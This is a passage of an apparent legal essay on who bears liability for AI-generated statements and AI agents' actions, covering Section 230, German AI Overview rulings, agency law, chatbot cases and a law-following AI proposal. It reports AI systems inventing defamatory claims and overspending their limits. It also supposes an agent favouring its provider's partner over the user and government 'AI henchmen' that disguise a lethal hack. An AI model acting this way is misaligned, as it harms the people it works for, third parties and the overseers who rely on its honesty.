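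The immunity is weaker for AI summaries. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, as a much clearer case than the social-media feeds that courts have argued over for years. But Google's protection depends partly on what the summary adds. "One customer reports that she kept a deposit" is a new sentence, but the damaging claim is still the customer's, so Google would have a decent claim to immunity under the Roommates.com test. "She is known for fraud and has lost her licence" contains an accusation that nobody made, so Google's system has in effect created the damaging claim, as an editor would by deleting the "not" from a denial.

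The company would also have to identify the other person who provided the information. This is hard when a chatbot answers from its training, without looking anything up, because a language model doesn't keep a record of which documents led to which sentence. The Alaska trip in the law professor's case was invented, so it had no source.

Finally, suppose an AI agent reads the summary, cancels the plumber's next job and takes back the deposit. She can sue for breach of contract without mentioning what anyone published. In a similar case in 2019, the Ninth Circuit let Santa Monica punish HomeAway, a holiday-rental site, for processing bookings of unlicensed homes. The court reasoned that the city was regulating the transactions, not the listings. The cancelled job would fall outside Section 230 even if a court decided that every word in the summary came from other people.

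### The advertising cases

The nearest American rulings concern fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam adverts that used his likeness. In 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta* on Section 230 grounds. Forrest had alleged that Meta's software adjusted the adverts' appearance to get more people to click, and so did more than carry them.

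In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had generated some of the false statements in scam adverts on its platforms. They had lost money in a *pump-and-dump*, a scheme in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. According to Rebecca Tushnet's blog (2026), the television investor Kevin O'Leary seemed to be promoting a private group for stock tips in one advert. The plaintiffs said that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to go with an advertiser's message.

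In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without "inspiration from the scammers", but found that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Meta therefore had no immunity, at least at that stage, for helping to write the adverts. On the same day he dismissed a companion case about the same kind of fraud, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. He considered those algorithms neutral tools, so Meta was immune for distributing the adverts.

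Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that *Bouck* can be read as a general rule that immunity doesn't cover any part of a model's output that is new rather than repeated from its source or the user's text. That reading may be too broad, because under the Roommates.com test, new wording matters only if it contributes to the fraud. A tool that turned "guaranteed returns" into "returns you can count on" would therefore be a closer case than one that invented an endorsement.

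The plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost anyway. On June 11 Seeborg dismissed their claims because a federal law bars many securities fraud class actions based on state law. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta made false statements. That argument brought their case under the other law, which covers claims that false statements led people to buy shares. Goldman notes that another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still use the defenses available to any other defendant.

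A federal appeals court in Philadelphia took a harder line than *Suddeth* in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's recommendation feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Other users had made the videos, but the court relied on *Moody*, in which a Supreme Court majority described curating a feed as a company's own expression. The court reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's expression, they weren't information provided by another, so Section 230 did not apply.

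The many critics of *Anderson* have a point, because Congress wrote Section 230 to protect services that edit. A newspaper's choice of letters is expressive even though other people wrote the letters. That argument is harder to apply to generated text, because there is no underlying work by someone else for the company to select. An AI company that argues in one case that its model's answers express its own editorial judgment will struggle to argue in another that they came from someone else. xAI may have to make both arguments. It called the development of Grok expressive in its Colorado case, and three Tennessee teenagers are now suing it over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expects the teenagers' case to test Section 230.

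### Should the immunity cover generated text?

The best textual argument for immunity is the statute's rarely quoted definition of an interactive computer service. It includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise and translate it. Congress evidently thought that a service could do all of this and still be carrying other people's information, even though translation produces entirely new words. A summary is more or less a digest, and Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, observe that people already use chatbots as a kind of search engine.

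Supporters add that a model's output comes from outside the company, because the model recombines text that other people wrote and does so only when a user asks. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because it produces nothing until someone prompts it. If a man tells a chatbot to write a review accusing his dentist of theft, and then posts it, it seems fair to say that he provided the accusation. The worry from *Smith v. California* and *Zeran* that fear of liability leads companies to block too much also applies here, and lawsuits may put a small company out of business even if it wins them.

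Chris Cox disagrees. He told The Washington Post in March 2023 that the immunity covers a service only if it didn't help create the content, so Section 230 won't apply when ChatGPT creates something unlawful. Wyden took the same view. A legislator's later opinion doesn't bind any court, but the statute's words "in whole or in part" support him. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument that year, saying that software that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, who discuss AI libel in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, also think Section 230 doesn't protect generated content.

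The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contends that the recombination argument should fail when the victim can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot generated it. The article also cites Volokh's observation that people, too, rearrange words they have met before when they speak. If rearranging words were enough for immunity, columnists would not count as the authors of their own columns.

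The argument from the user's prompt is better, but it covers fewer cases than its supporters want. It works for the man and his dentist, but not when someone asks "who is this plumber?" and gets a false criminal record in reply, because that question contained no accusation. *Anderson* gives AI companies some support. The court stressed that TikTok's feed had pushed the video without any request, and noted that a video a child had searched for might be different. A chatbot's answer always responds to a request, but unlike a video found through a search, it isn't something another person made.

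On balance, Cox seems right about invented statements and probably wrong about some faithful summaries. But a rule that follows this line might make the developer liable while protecting the people who spread the falsehood, unless their own prompts or data helped to produce it. Section 230 protects users and other websites as well as the company that runs the service. If the developer of a model is the information content provider, a shop that displays the model's answer unchanged, or a person who copies it onto a forum, could argue that "another" provided it. California's Supreme Court has already protected a woman who reposted somebody else's email.

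### Why companies rarely raise the defence

Technology companies normally invoke Section 230 at the first opportunity, so its near absence from chatbot cases is surprising. OpenAI won the Georgia libel case *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025 on ordinary fault and damages principles, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court did not address the statute in its 2025 order in the *Garcia* case against Character Technologies. Mealey's (2026) reports that in *Keene v. Google*, a Chicago libel case, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop an ordinary reader from taking an AI Overview as fact. Meta did raise Section 230 in *Bouck*, but that case concerned adverts, which have an obvious outside author in the advertiser who ordered them.

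Companies haven't explained their silence, but several motives are plausible. A loss would create a precedent that every later plaintiff could cite, whereas a win on disclaimers does the industry no harm. The defence also contradicts the companies' claim to judges that a model's answers are the developer's own expression, and it is hard to reconcile with their position in copyright law, where they want courts to see their output as new. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists a recent Ninth Circuit victory for GitHub and OpenAI that depended on their coding tools generating new works instead of altered copies. A company that has won on that basis won't be keen to argue that its chatbot only passes on what other people wrote.

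### The Munich ruling

A German court has decided the question that American courts have so far avoided. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about two publishing companies (case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

In January the publishers had found that a search for their shop's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". It described dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The system had mixed up the publishers with companies that trick people into paid subscriptions. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

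They complained on February 2 by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so they used its online form. A search on February 10 still gave a similar answer. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes between a *direct interferer*, whose own conduct causes the harm, and an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court put search engines in the indirect group. They have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because nobody can check the whole web and people couldn't use the internet without search. Google argued that an AI Overview belongs in the same group because it automatically displays information from third parties and links to them.

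The Munich judges gave three reasons for treating Google as a direct interferer. The overview had its own wording and structure. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google counted as a mere intermediary, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. The court also thought that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and that people can manage well on the web without AI summaries.

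The last of the three reasons also applies to Section 230. A host's immunity shifts responsibility from the company that carries a statement to the person who made it. When a machine invents the statement, no person made it, so the immunity would leave the victim with no one to hold responsible.

Google's lawyers also told the court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges were not persuaded. They reasoned that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and that the feature would lose much of its purpose if users had to check every link. A similar argument about disclaimers helped OpenAI win in Georgia.

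The court did not need to ask what Google knew or intended, because a German order to stop a false statement requires no fault. But the lack of human intent hurt Google elsewhere in the judgment. One of the contested statements was legally an opinion, which German law protects strongly. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the judges gave this opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed no one's conviction. Google was therefore liable for the words as its own but did not get full protection for them as opinion. A company might fairly complain about that combination, although Google would probably have lost on this statement anyway, since the opinion rested on a connection that didn't exist.

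Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory's reach is easy to overstate. The court left open whether Google must check an overview only after someone complains, since these publishers had complained twice. If later courts adopt that rule, Google will be treated more like a distributor than a newspaper, though unlike a distributor it will have to investigate violations that aren't obvious. The publishers also lost on two statements. One, about a debt collector, wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the other didn't appear in either overview.

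The order is provisional because the publishers asked for urgent relief rather than a full trial. Google has announced an appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company says the case is about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. There seems to be no appeal decision yet.

Google will probably rely on a Berlin court's decision in a trademark and unfair competition case, which came four days after the Munich ruling and reached a different result. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges thought users understand an AI summary to come from other websites, with Google providing only the technical framework. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach, partly because the summaries respond to users' prompts and draw on outside sources, and partly because it fears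 that full liability would lead to excessive blocking.

The Berlin description fits an accurate summary but not the Munich facts, because the outside sources there did not contain the accusation. The prompt is also a weak excuse in the Munich case, because Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" after the publisher's name.

### Wolf River and the limits of the publisher label

In a very similar American case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, one AI Overview named Wolf River among the solar lenders that the state's attorney general had sued over hidden fees. The attorney general had sued some lenders, but not Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and several variations when no such lawsuit existed. Wolf River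 estimated its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million.

If Google answers that it only summarised the web, as it did in Munich, it will meet the same difficulty. Summarising a news report about other companies doesn't explain how Wolf River's name got into the summary. In American terms, the name is what makes the sentence libellous, and Google's system added it. The case has been slow to reach that question. Google tried to move it to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan found in January that the company had asked too late, so the lawsuit returned to the Minnesota courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

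Judges are letting libel claims over AI-generated text proceed. In July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss one in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). In September, the judge in *Keene* allowed part of that case to go ahead. James Keene is a former FBI operative who got close to a suspected serial killer in prison, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. His complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google's system described him as serving life for the murders of three women, and attributed the life sentence to a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. The system had probably confused Keene with the suspected killer.

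Later events in Keene's case, if his allegations are true, show a weakness in calling the company a publisher. Keene complained, and Google apologised privately. A newspaper could have withdrawn the article. But Keene alleges that a new overview in June 2026 again said he had received a life sentence, that one in July called him a drug and gun dealer, and that one in September called him a former drug kingpin. Google told the Munich court that the contested text in that case had disappeared after an update, and the judges replied that nobody could reliably rule out its return. The usual remedies against a publisher, a correction and an order not to repeat the statement, are designed for a fixed text. Google would instead have to change how its system generates answers about Keene.

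## AI as the agent of the person it works for

When an AI agent orders goods its owner never wanted, the seller wants to know who will pay and has little reason to ask whose words the order contained. The labels "publisher" and "host" are of little use here, but lawyers have had rules for centuries for orders that one person places on behalf of another.

The most cautious version of the actor framing borrows from agency law. It treats the AI system like an employee or a broker and makes the person it works for responsible for what it does. Bolder versions would give the system legal duties or a legal form of its own.

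### How an agent binds a principal

Suppose the online shop that overpaid the refund needs more kettles, which it sells for $30 each. The owner tells her buyer to order 100 by Friday and spend no more than $2,000. The buyer orders 100 kettles for $3,000, so the shop will make no profit on them. Agency law covers every step of this if the buyer is a human employee, but the law has more gaps if the buyer is an AI agent with access to the shop's supplier accounts.

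The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, requires the principal to show that she wants someone to act for her and under her control, and requires the agent to agree. They needn't sign anything or use the word "agent". The human buyer agreed when he took the job, but the AI agent never agreed, because the owner just installed it and typed an instruction. A strict judge could decide that there is no agency relationship for that reason, but the remaining steps show how the law would apply if the judge overlooked the missing consent.

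*Actual authority* covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, illustrate it with an urgent delivery in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). A boss hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have cost $75. The boss set no spending limit and the delivery was urgent, so the assistant probably had *implied authority* to choose the more expensive service. The same reasoning doesn't cover the kettle purchase, because the owner named a figure.

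Judges could read instructions to an AI agent in the same way, though not always easily. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai think it would make sense to read in an implied instruction to get the best price. But if bird flu has just pushed up the price of eggs, it isn't obvious whether a reasonable shopper would pay a lot or buy none.

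*Apparent authority* protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Suppose the supplier has filled orders from the shop's account for a year, the owner has always paid, and nobody has told the supplier about the $2,000 limit. If the buyer then places a $3,000 order, the shop owes the supplier the full amount, even though the buyer disobeyed the owner. The result would be different if the owner had told the supplier about the limit, or if the order had been for 100,000 kettles, because a reasonable supplier would check an order that large with the owner.

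This part of the doctrine suits AI agents well because the supplier's belief rests on the shop's conduct, not on what goes on inside the buyer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a 2026 article about apparent authority in customer service, cites a post on a British legal-advice forum about a customer who ordered more than £8,000 worth of goods after a chat assistant offered 80% off. The article argues that a business that lets a chatbot speak for it should stand behind what the chatbot says. Apparent authority would be slightly less generous to the customer, who would have a good claim if the offer looked like a clearance sale but a poor one if it was obviously a mistake.

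A principal can also *ratify* an act, which means accepting it afterwards. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers.

The agent owes duties to the principal in return. He must obey her lawful instructions, take reasonable care, tell her what she would want to know, and put her interests ahead of his own. An agent who exceeds his authority may have to cover the loss. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent authorized to spend $100 spends $150 and owes the principal $50. By the same reasoning, the human buyer would owe the shop $1,000. The AI agent has no money, so the owner bears the loss unless she can recover it from the developer.

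An agent's loyalty matters even when it stays within the user's budget. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user of the AI agent may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

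Finally, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised him carefully. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*. Suppose the buyer, hoping for a discount, falsely tells the supplier in an email that a rival's kettles have caught fire. The rival can sue the shop. The rule generally doesn't extend to independent contractors, because the client doesn't control how they do their work. It also doesn't cover wrongs that an employee commits after leaving his work to pursue business of his own.

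### Why apply it to software

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the most thorough case that agency law is useful for understanding AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines agency law with *principal-agent theory*, the branch of economics that studies what goes wrong when people delegate work to someone who knows more about it than they do. Its main example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves out what to sell, to whom, and by what methods, and no user could write one that covered everything. Agency law has always had to deal with incomplete instructions, and it requires the agent to interpret them reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification.

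Kolt finds that other old problems with human agents also arise with AI agents. An employer can't easily tell how good a job candidate is, or whether an employee has done the work well, and users have much the same difficulty with AI agents. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or there is an emergency. AI agents can already create further AI agents to help them, and it is unclear when they should need permission.

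The product view fits these problems less well. The AI agent that paid $3,000 for kettles may be well made for most customers and still have done something its owner told it not to do. Under agency law, a court would consider her instruction directly instead of asking whether the software has a defect.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior argues for *strict liability*, under which the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She draws an analogy with an employer's liability for its employees (*respondeat superior*), which she prefers to other analogies scholars have proposed for AI systems, including products and animals. Under strict liability, the rival kettle maker could recover damages from the shop without hiring an expert to examine a language model. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors whom Kolt cites, add that people shouldn't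 get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. If the shop would have been liable for a human buyer's email, it seems unfair to let it avoid liability by using an AI agent instead.

An employer, however, is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a court applying the analogy must first find something in the software's conduct that counts as one. If the wrong is carelessness, the court could compare the email with what a careful human buyer would have written, but wrongs that depend on knowledge or intent are harder to establish.

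### Why a program is not a legal agent

The Restatement rejects the idea in a short comment, which says that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent under the common law and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt points out that the sentence about instrumentalities begins with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later. Kolt also notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed, including one who argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it like one. These are fair points about a comment written long before language models, but Kolt acknowledges an apparent consensus that AI agents can't legally be agents today.

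Desai and Riedl give better reasons for the exclusion. Software can't give the consent that creates an agency relationship. It also doesn't fear being sued, losing its pay or going to prison, and those fears make human agents respect their duties.

The objection that an AI agent never consented is weaker than it seems, because an agent's consent matters when he takes on duties and risks, and an AI agent takes on none. The supplier loses nothing from the AI's lack of consent, provided that the owner consented, which she did by choosing to have it place orders for her.

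The objection about punishment is harder to answer, and Kolt largely accepts it. He cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that robots maximise whatever their programmers choose, which may not be money. A developer could try to build an AI agent that valued its own money, but then it would have a reason to cheat its principal, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than greed. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, for example, it fell for customers' tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold items at a loss, and no bonus scheme would have fixed those failures.

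These objections weaken the rules that bind the agent far more than the rules that protect outsiders. An AI agent can't repay the $1,000 or fear dismissal, so its duties of obedience and loyalty can't be enforced unless some person is responsible for them. But apparent authority and employer liability already make the principal pay, and the principal does care about money.

Desai and Riedl also worry that talk of agents will encourage companies to disown their software. If people think of an AI agent as a person, its owner can blame the agent for the damage. Agency law could even support that claim, because a principal is generally not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, concludes that the doctrine fails exactly when an AI system's autonomy causes the most trouble. Matthew Oliver similarly argues that because liability depends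 on control, the owner of an AI agent could escape liability by controlling the agent less.

Existing law partly addresses this problem. Whether someone is an employee depends on the employer's *right* to control the work, so an employer doesn't escape liability by being absent. The Restatement also makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, as Kolt notes, and giving an AI agent unsupervised access to the company's bank account could easily be negligent. But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably.

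Kolt avoids much of the criticism because he uses agency law only as an "analytic lens" and doesn't ask courts to apply its doctrines directly. To assign liability, he would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This is safer than Lior's position, but it doesn't tell the supplier whether he will get his $3,000. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties who make contracts with agents. They are right in the kettle case, since the supplier is the person most likely to sue.

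They propose using agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and preventing as many as possible in software. The owner can only tell a human buyer to stay under $2,000, but she can cap an AI agent's orders in software, just as she could have capped the refunds. They also note that an AI agent can buy something only if the seller's systems allow it, usually through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. To make agents loyal, they propose that developers train their models to put the user's interests first and to reveal conflicts of interest.

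The spending limit is an excellent idea that any sensible shop would use. The point about sellers' cooperation is weaker. Kolt describes Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls through websites much as a human customer does. Amazon has sued Perplexity over an AI shopping assistant that it didn't want in its store. If the owner forgot to set the limit, a judge would still need a rule about who pays.

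### Electronic agents

American legislatures dealt with part of this problem before language models existed, without relying on agency law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it.

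The shop therefore can't get out of the $3,000 order by saying that no human agreed to it. However, E-SIGN applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it doesn't define when an action is attributable. The official comments to the 1999 model law treat an electronic agent as a tool and its user as responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. On that view the shop must pay, whatever instructions the owner gave the software. The comments also acknowledge that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they leave it to the courts to adapt.

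The model law also has a rule for mistakes, but it only protects a human who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's machine, such as a customer who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. A shop owner whose own machine places a mistaken order would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which might help her if the supplier knew or should have known that the order was wrong.

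So "electronic agent" is a misleading name. The statutes treat the program as an instrument, although the outcome is close to what agency law would produce through apparent authority. They don't address loyalty. Because the rival harmed by the false email has no contract with anyone, they don't cover him either.

### A promised refund and a promised 100,000 yuan

Air Canada has tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for about $1,640 Canadian and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. In February 2023, an employee admitted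 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission." He took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and replied that it was just a part of Air Canada's website. The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a human agent, since companies are normally liable for what their representatives tell customers in the course of their work.

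Rivers decided the case as *negligent misrepresentation*. He didn't use agency law or hold that the chatbot had made a contract. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fares and the reduced ones, so Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had offered. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

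In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China found a company not liable in a case that looks similar at first. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the fullest account. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the campus didn't exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot still said the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

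The court held that the offer bound nobody. An AI system has no legal status in Chinese civil law, so it can't make a promise itself or serve as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company hadn't used the chatbot as a tool to set or convey its own intentions, and it had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. Liang also had no good reason, under ordinary social and business customs, to rely on a randomly generated promise.

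Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in the same newspaper that whether an AI system can declare an intention is fundamentally a question about its legal status. Legal status can't be the full explanation, since a vending machine has none either and its owner still has to hand over the drink. The court's point about tools seems more important, because it suggests that a company would be bound if it did use an AI system to express its intentions. The kettle shop would probably be bound, as its owner gave an AI agent access to supplier accounts so that it could place orders.

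Liang also claimed that the false information had made him miss the chance to apply, which was closer to Moffatt's claim. The court rejected this claim too. It applied an ordinary fault standard and found that the company had prominently warned users that answers might be wrong and had used common techniques to improve accuracy. Liang had no evidence of any loss.

The facts explain more of the difference between the two rulings than the countries do. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares, and a 90-day refund window is a plausible rule for an airline. The Chinese company ran a general chatbot, which offered a large sum during an argument about someone else's university. Moffatt bought two tickets because of the chatbot's answer, while Liang couldn't show that he had acted differently because of what he was told. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider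 Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the Chinese company gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

If Liang and Moffatt had swapped courts, Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia for lack of reliance and damage. Moffatt would have had a reasonable claim in Hangzhou, though a prominent warning might have defeated it.

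Neither decision treated the chatbot as a legal agent. Rivers called it part of a website and held the company liable, while the Hangzhou judges said it could not be an agent and found the company not liable. Declining to treat an AI system as an agent therefore doesn't determine whether the company is liable. A small-claims ruling and a Chinese trial judgment are also weak precedents, though a higher court may soon rule on the issue. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) describes a dispute over false statements by a chatbot on a German medical practice's website, in which an appeal can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

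### The company behind the software as the agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American judge applied agency law to an AI system's decisions, but the agent was Workday, not the AI system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

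Workday replied that it wasn't Mobley's employer, but federal job discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on that basis, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of deciding which applicants to reject, which human staff used to do. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants by its own rules. She also rejected the idea that delegating the decision to software should make a difference, since such an exception would leave a large gap in the discrimination laws.

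The ruling concerned only what Mobley had alleged, and there seems to be no decision yet on whether the software actually discriminated. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2024 order for the point about agency.

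Treating Workday as the agent avoids most of the objections to treating software as one. Workday can agree to act for an employer, and it has the money to pay a judgment and good reason to avoid one. The same approach could work for the shopping agent that chose the $450 offer over the $425 one. A court could treat its provider as the user's legal agent and hold the provider to the duty of loyalty. But providers write the terms of service, and Desai and Riedl expect those terms to disclaim responsibility for errors, as software companies' terms already do.

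## AI as an actor with duties or a legal form of its own

If an AI agent rather than a human buyer sends the false email about a rival's kettles, the agent breaches no duty, because the law imposes none on software. The rival can still accuse the shop or the developer of carelessness, but the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs doesn't apply, because the agent has committed no legal wrong.

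People often confuse two proposals because both treat the AI system as an actor in its own right, though neither would make it a legal person. One would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, so that they would have to refuse illegal orders. The other would put AI agents in charge of a new kind of company that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) proposes that the law treat AI agents as *legal actors*, meaning that it would recognise them as taking actions of their own and impose duties on them. A legal person has rights as well. Rights and duties usually go together, but a baby has rights and hardly any duties, so in principle an AI agent could have duties and no rights. The main historical example of people with legal duties and no rights is slavery, which the article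 mentions but rejects as a model. That history also raises the question of whether a society could keep denying rights to AI agents once it depended on them.

The case for imposing duties on AI agents is that they can read a law, work out what it requires and change what they do. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be perfectly reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder.

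Suppose the shop's owner tells her AI agent to find out what a rival pays for kettles by breaking into the rival's email. A law-following AI refuses but keeps ordering kettles for her. The article contrasts this with an *AI henchman*, which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves her interests. A henchman might also refuse to hack the email if the rival would probably notice and sue, but it would go ahead if nobody would notice. Holding principals liable for their AI agents' wrongs therefore restrains a henchman only where somebody is likely to catch it.

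The article's main concern is governments' use of AI agents. In one of its hypothetical cases, a team of government AI agents disguises its work as that of foreign hackers, hacks a self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. Such agents would carry out an order that human officials might refuse. Victims would also struggle to get justice, because various immunities protect the state and its officials from lawsuits.

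O'Keefe and colleagues would limit the duty to certain laws, starting with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, because it matters far more that an AI agent obeys the law against murder than the law against jaywalking. They would even consider letting it take an action that might turn out to be illegal, as people often must when the law is unclear. They want developers to train AI agents to be law-abiding in general and to look up the law as they go, instead of having programmers translate statutes into code, which earlier scholars assumed would be necessary. In one test they cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Current models are much better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle.

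Developers could instead train AI agents to follow ethical principles, and already do to some extent. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as the main constraint because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about what it means, whereas a few employees choose a company's ethical principles. This argument is good in a working democracy but much weaker in a country whose laws require officials to persecute people, and the article limits its claim about legitimacy to republics.

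### Who would enforce the duty

An AI agent can't pay a fine, so enforcing its duty requires holding people responsible. The article considers placing obligations on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agents law-following, and a user might be liable for knowingly using an AI henchman. Courts could enforce these rules after the event through damages, or through penalties even where no harm resulted. Congress could also let people sue the federal government when its AI henchmen hurt them.

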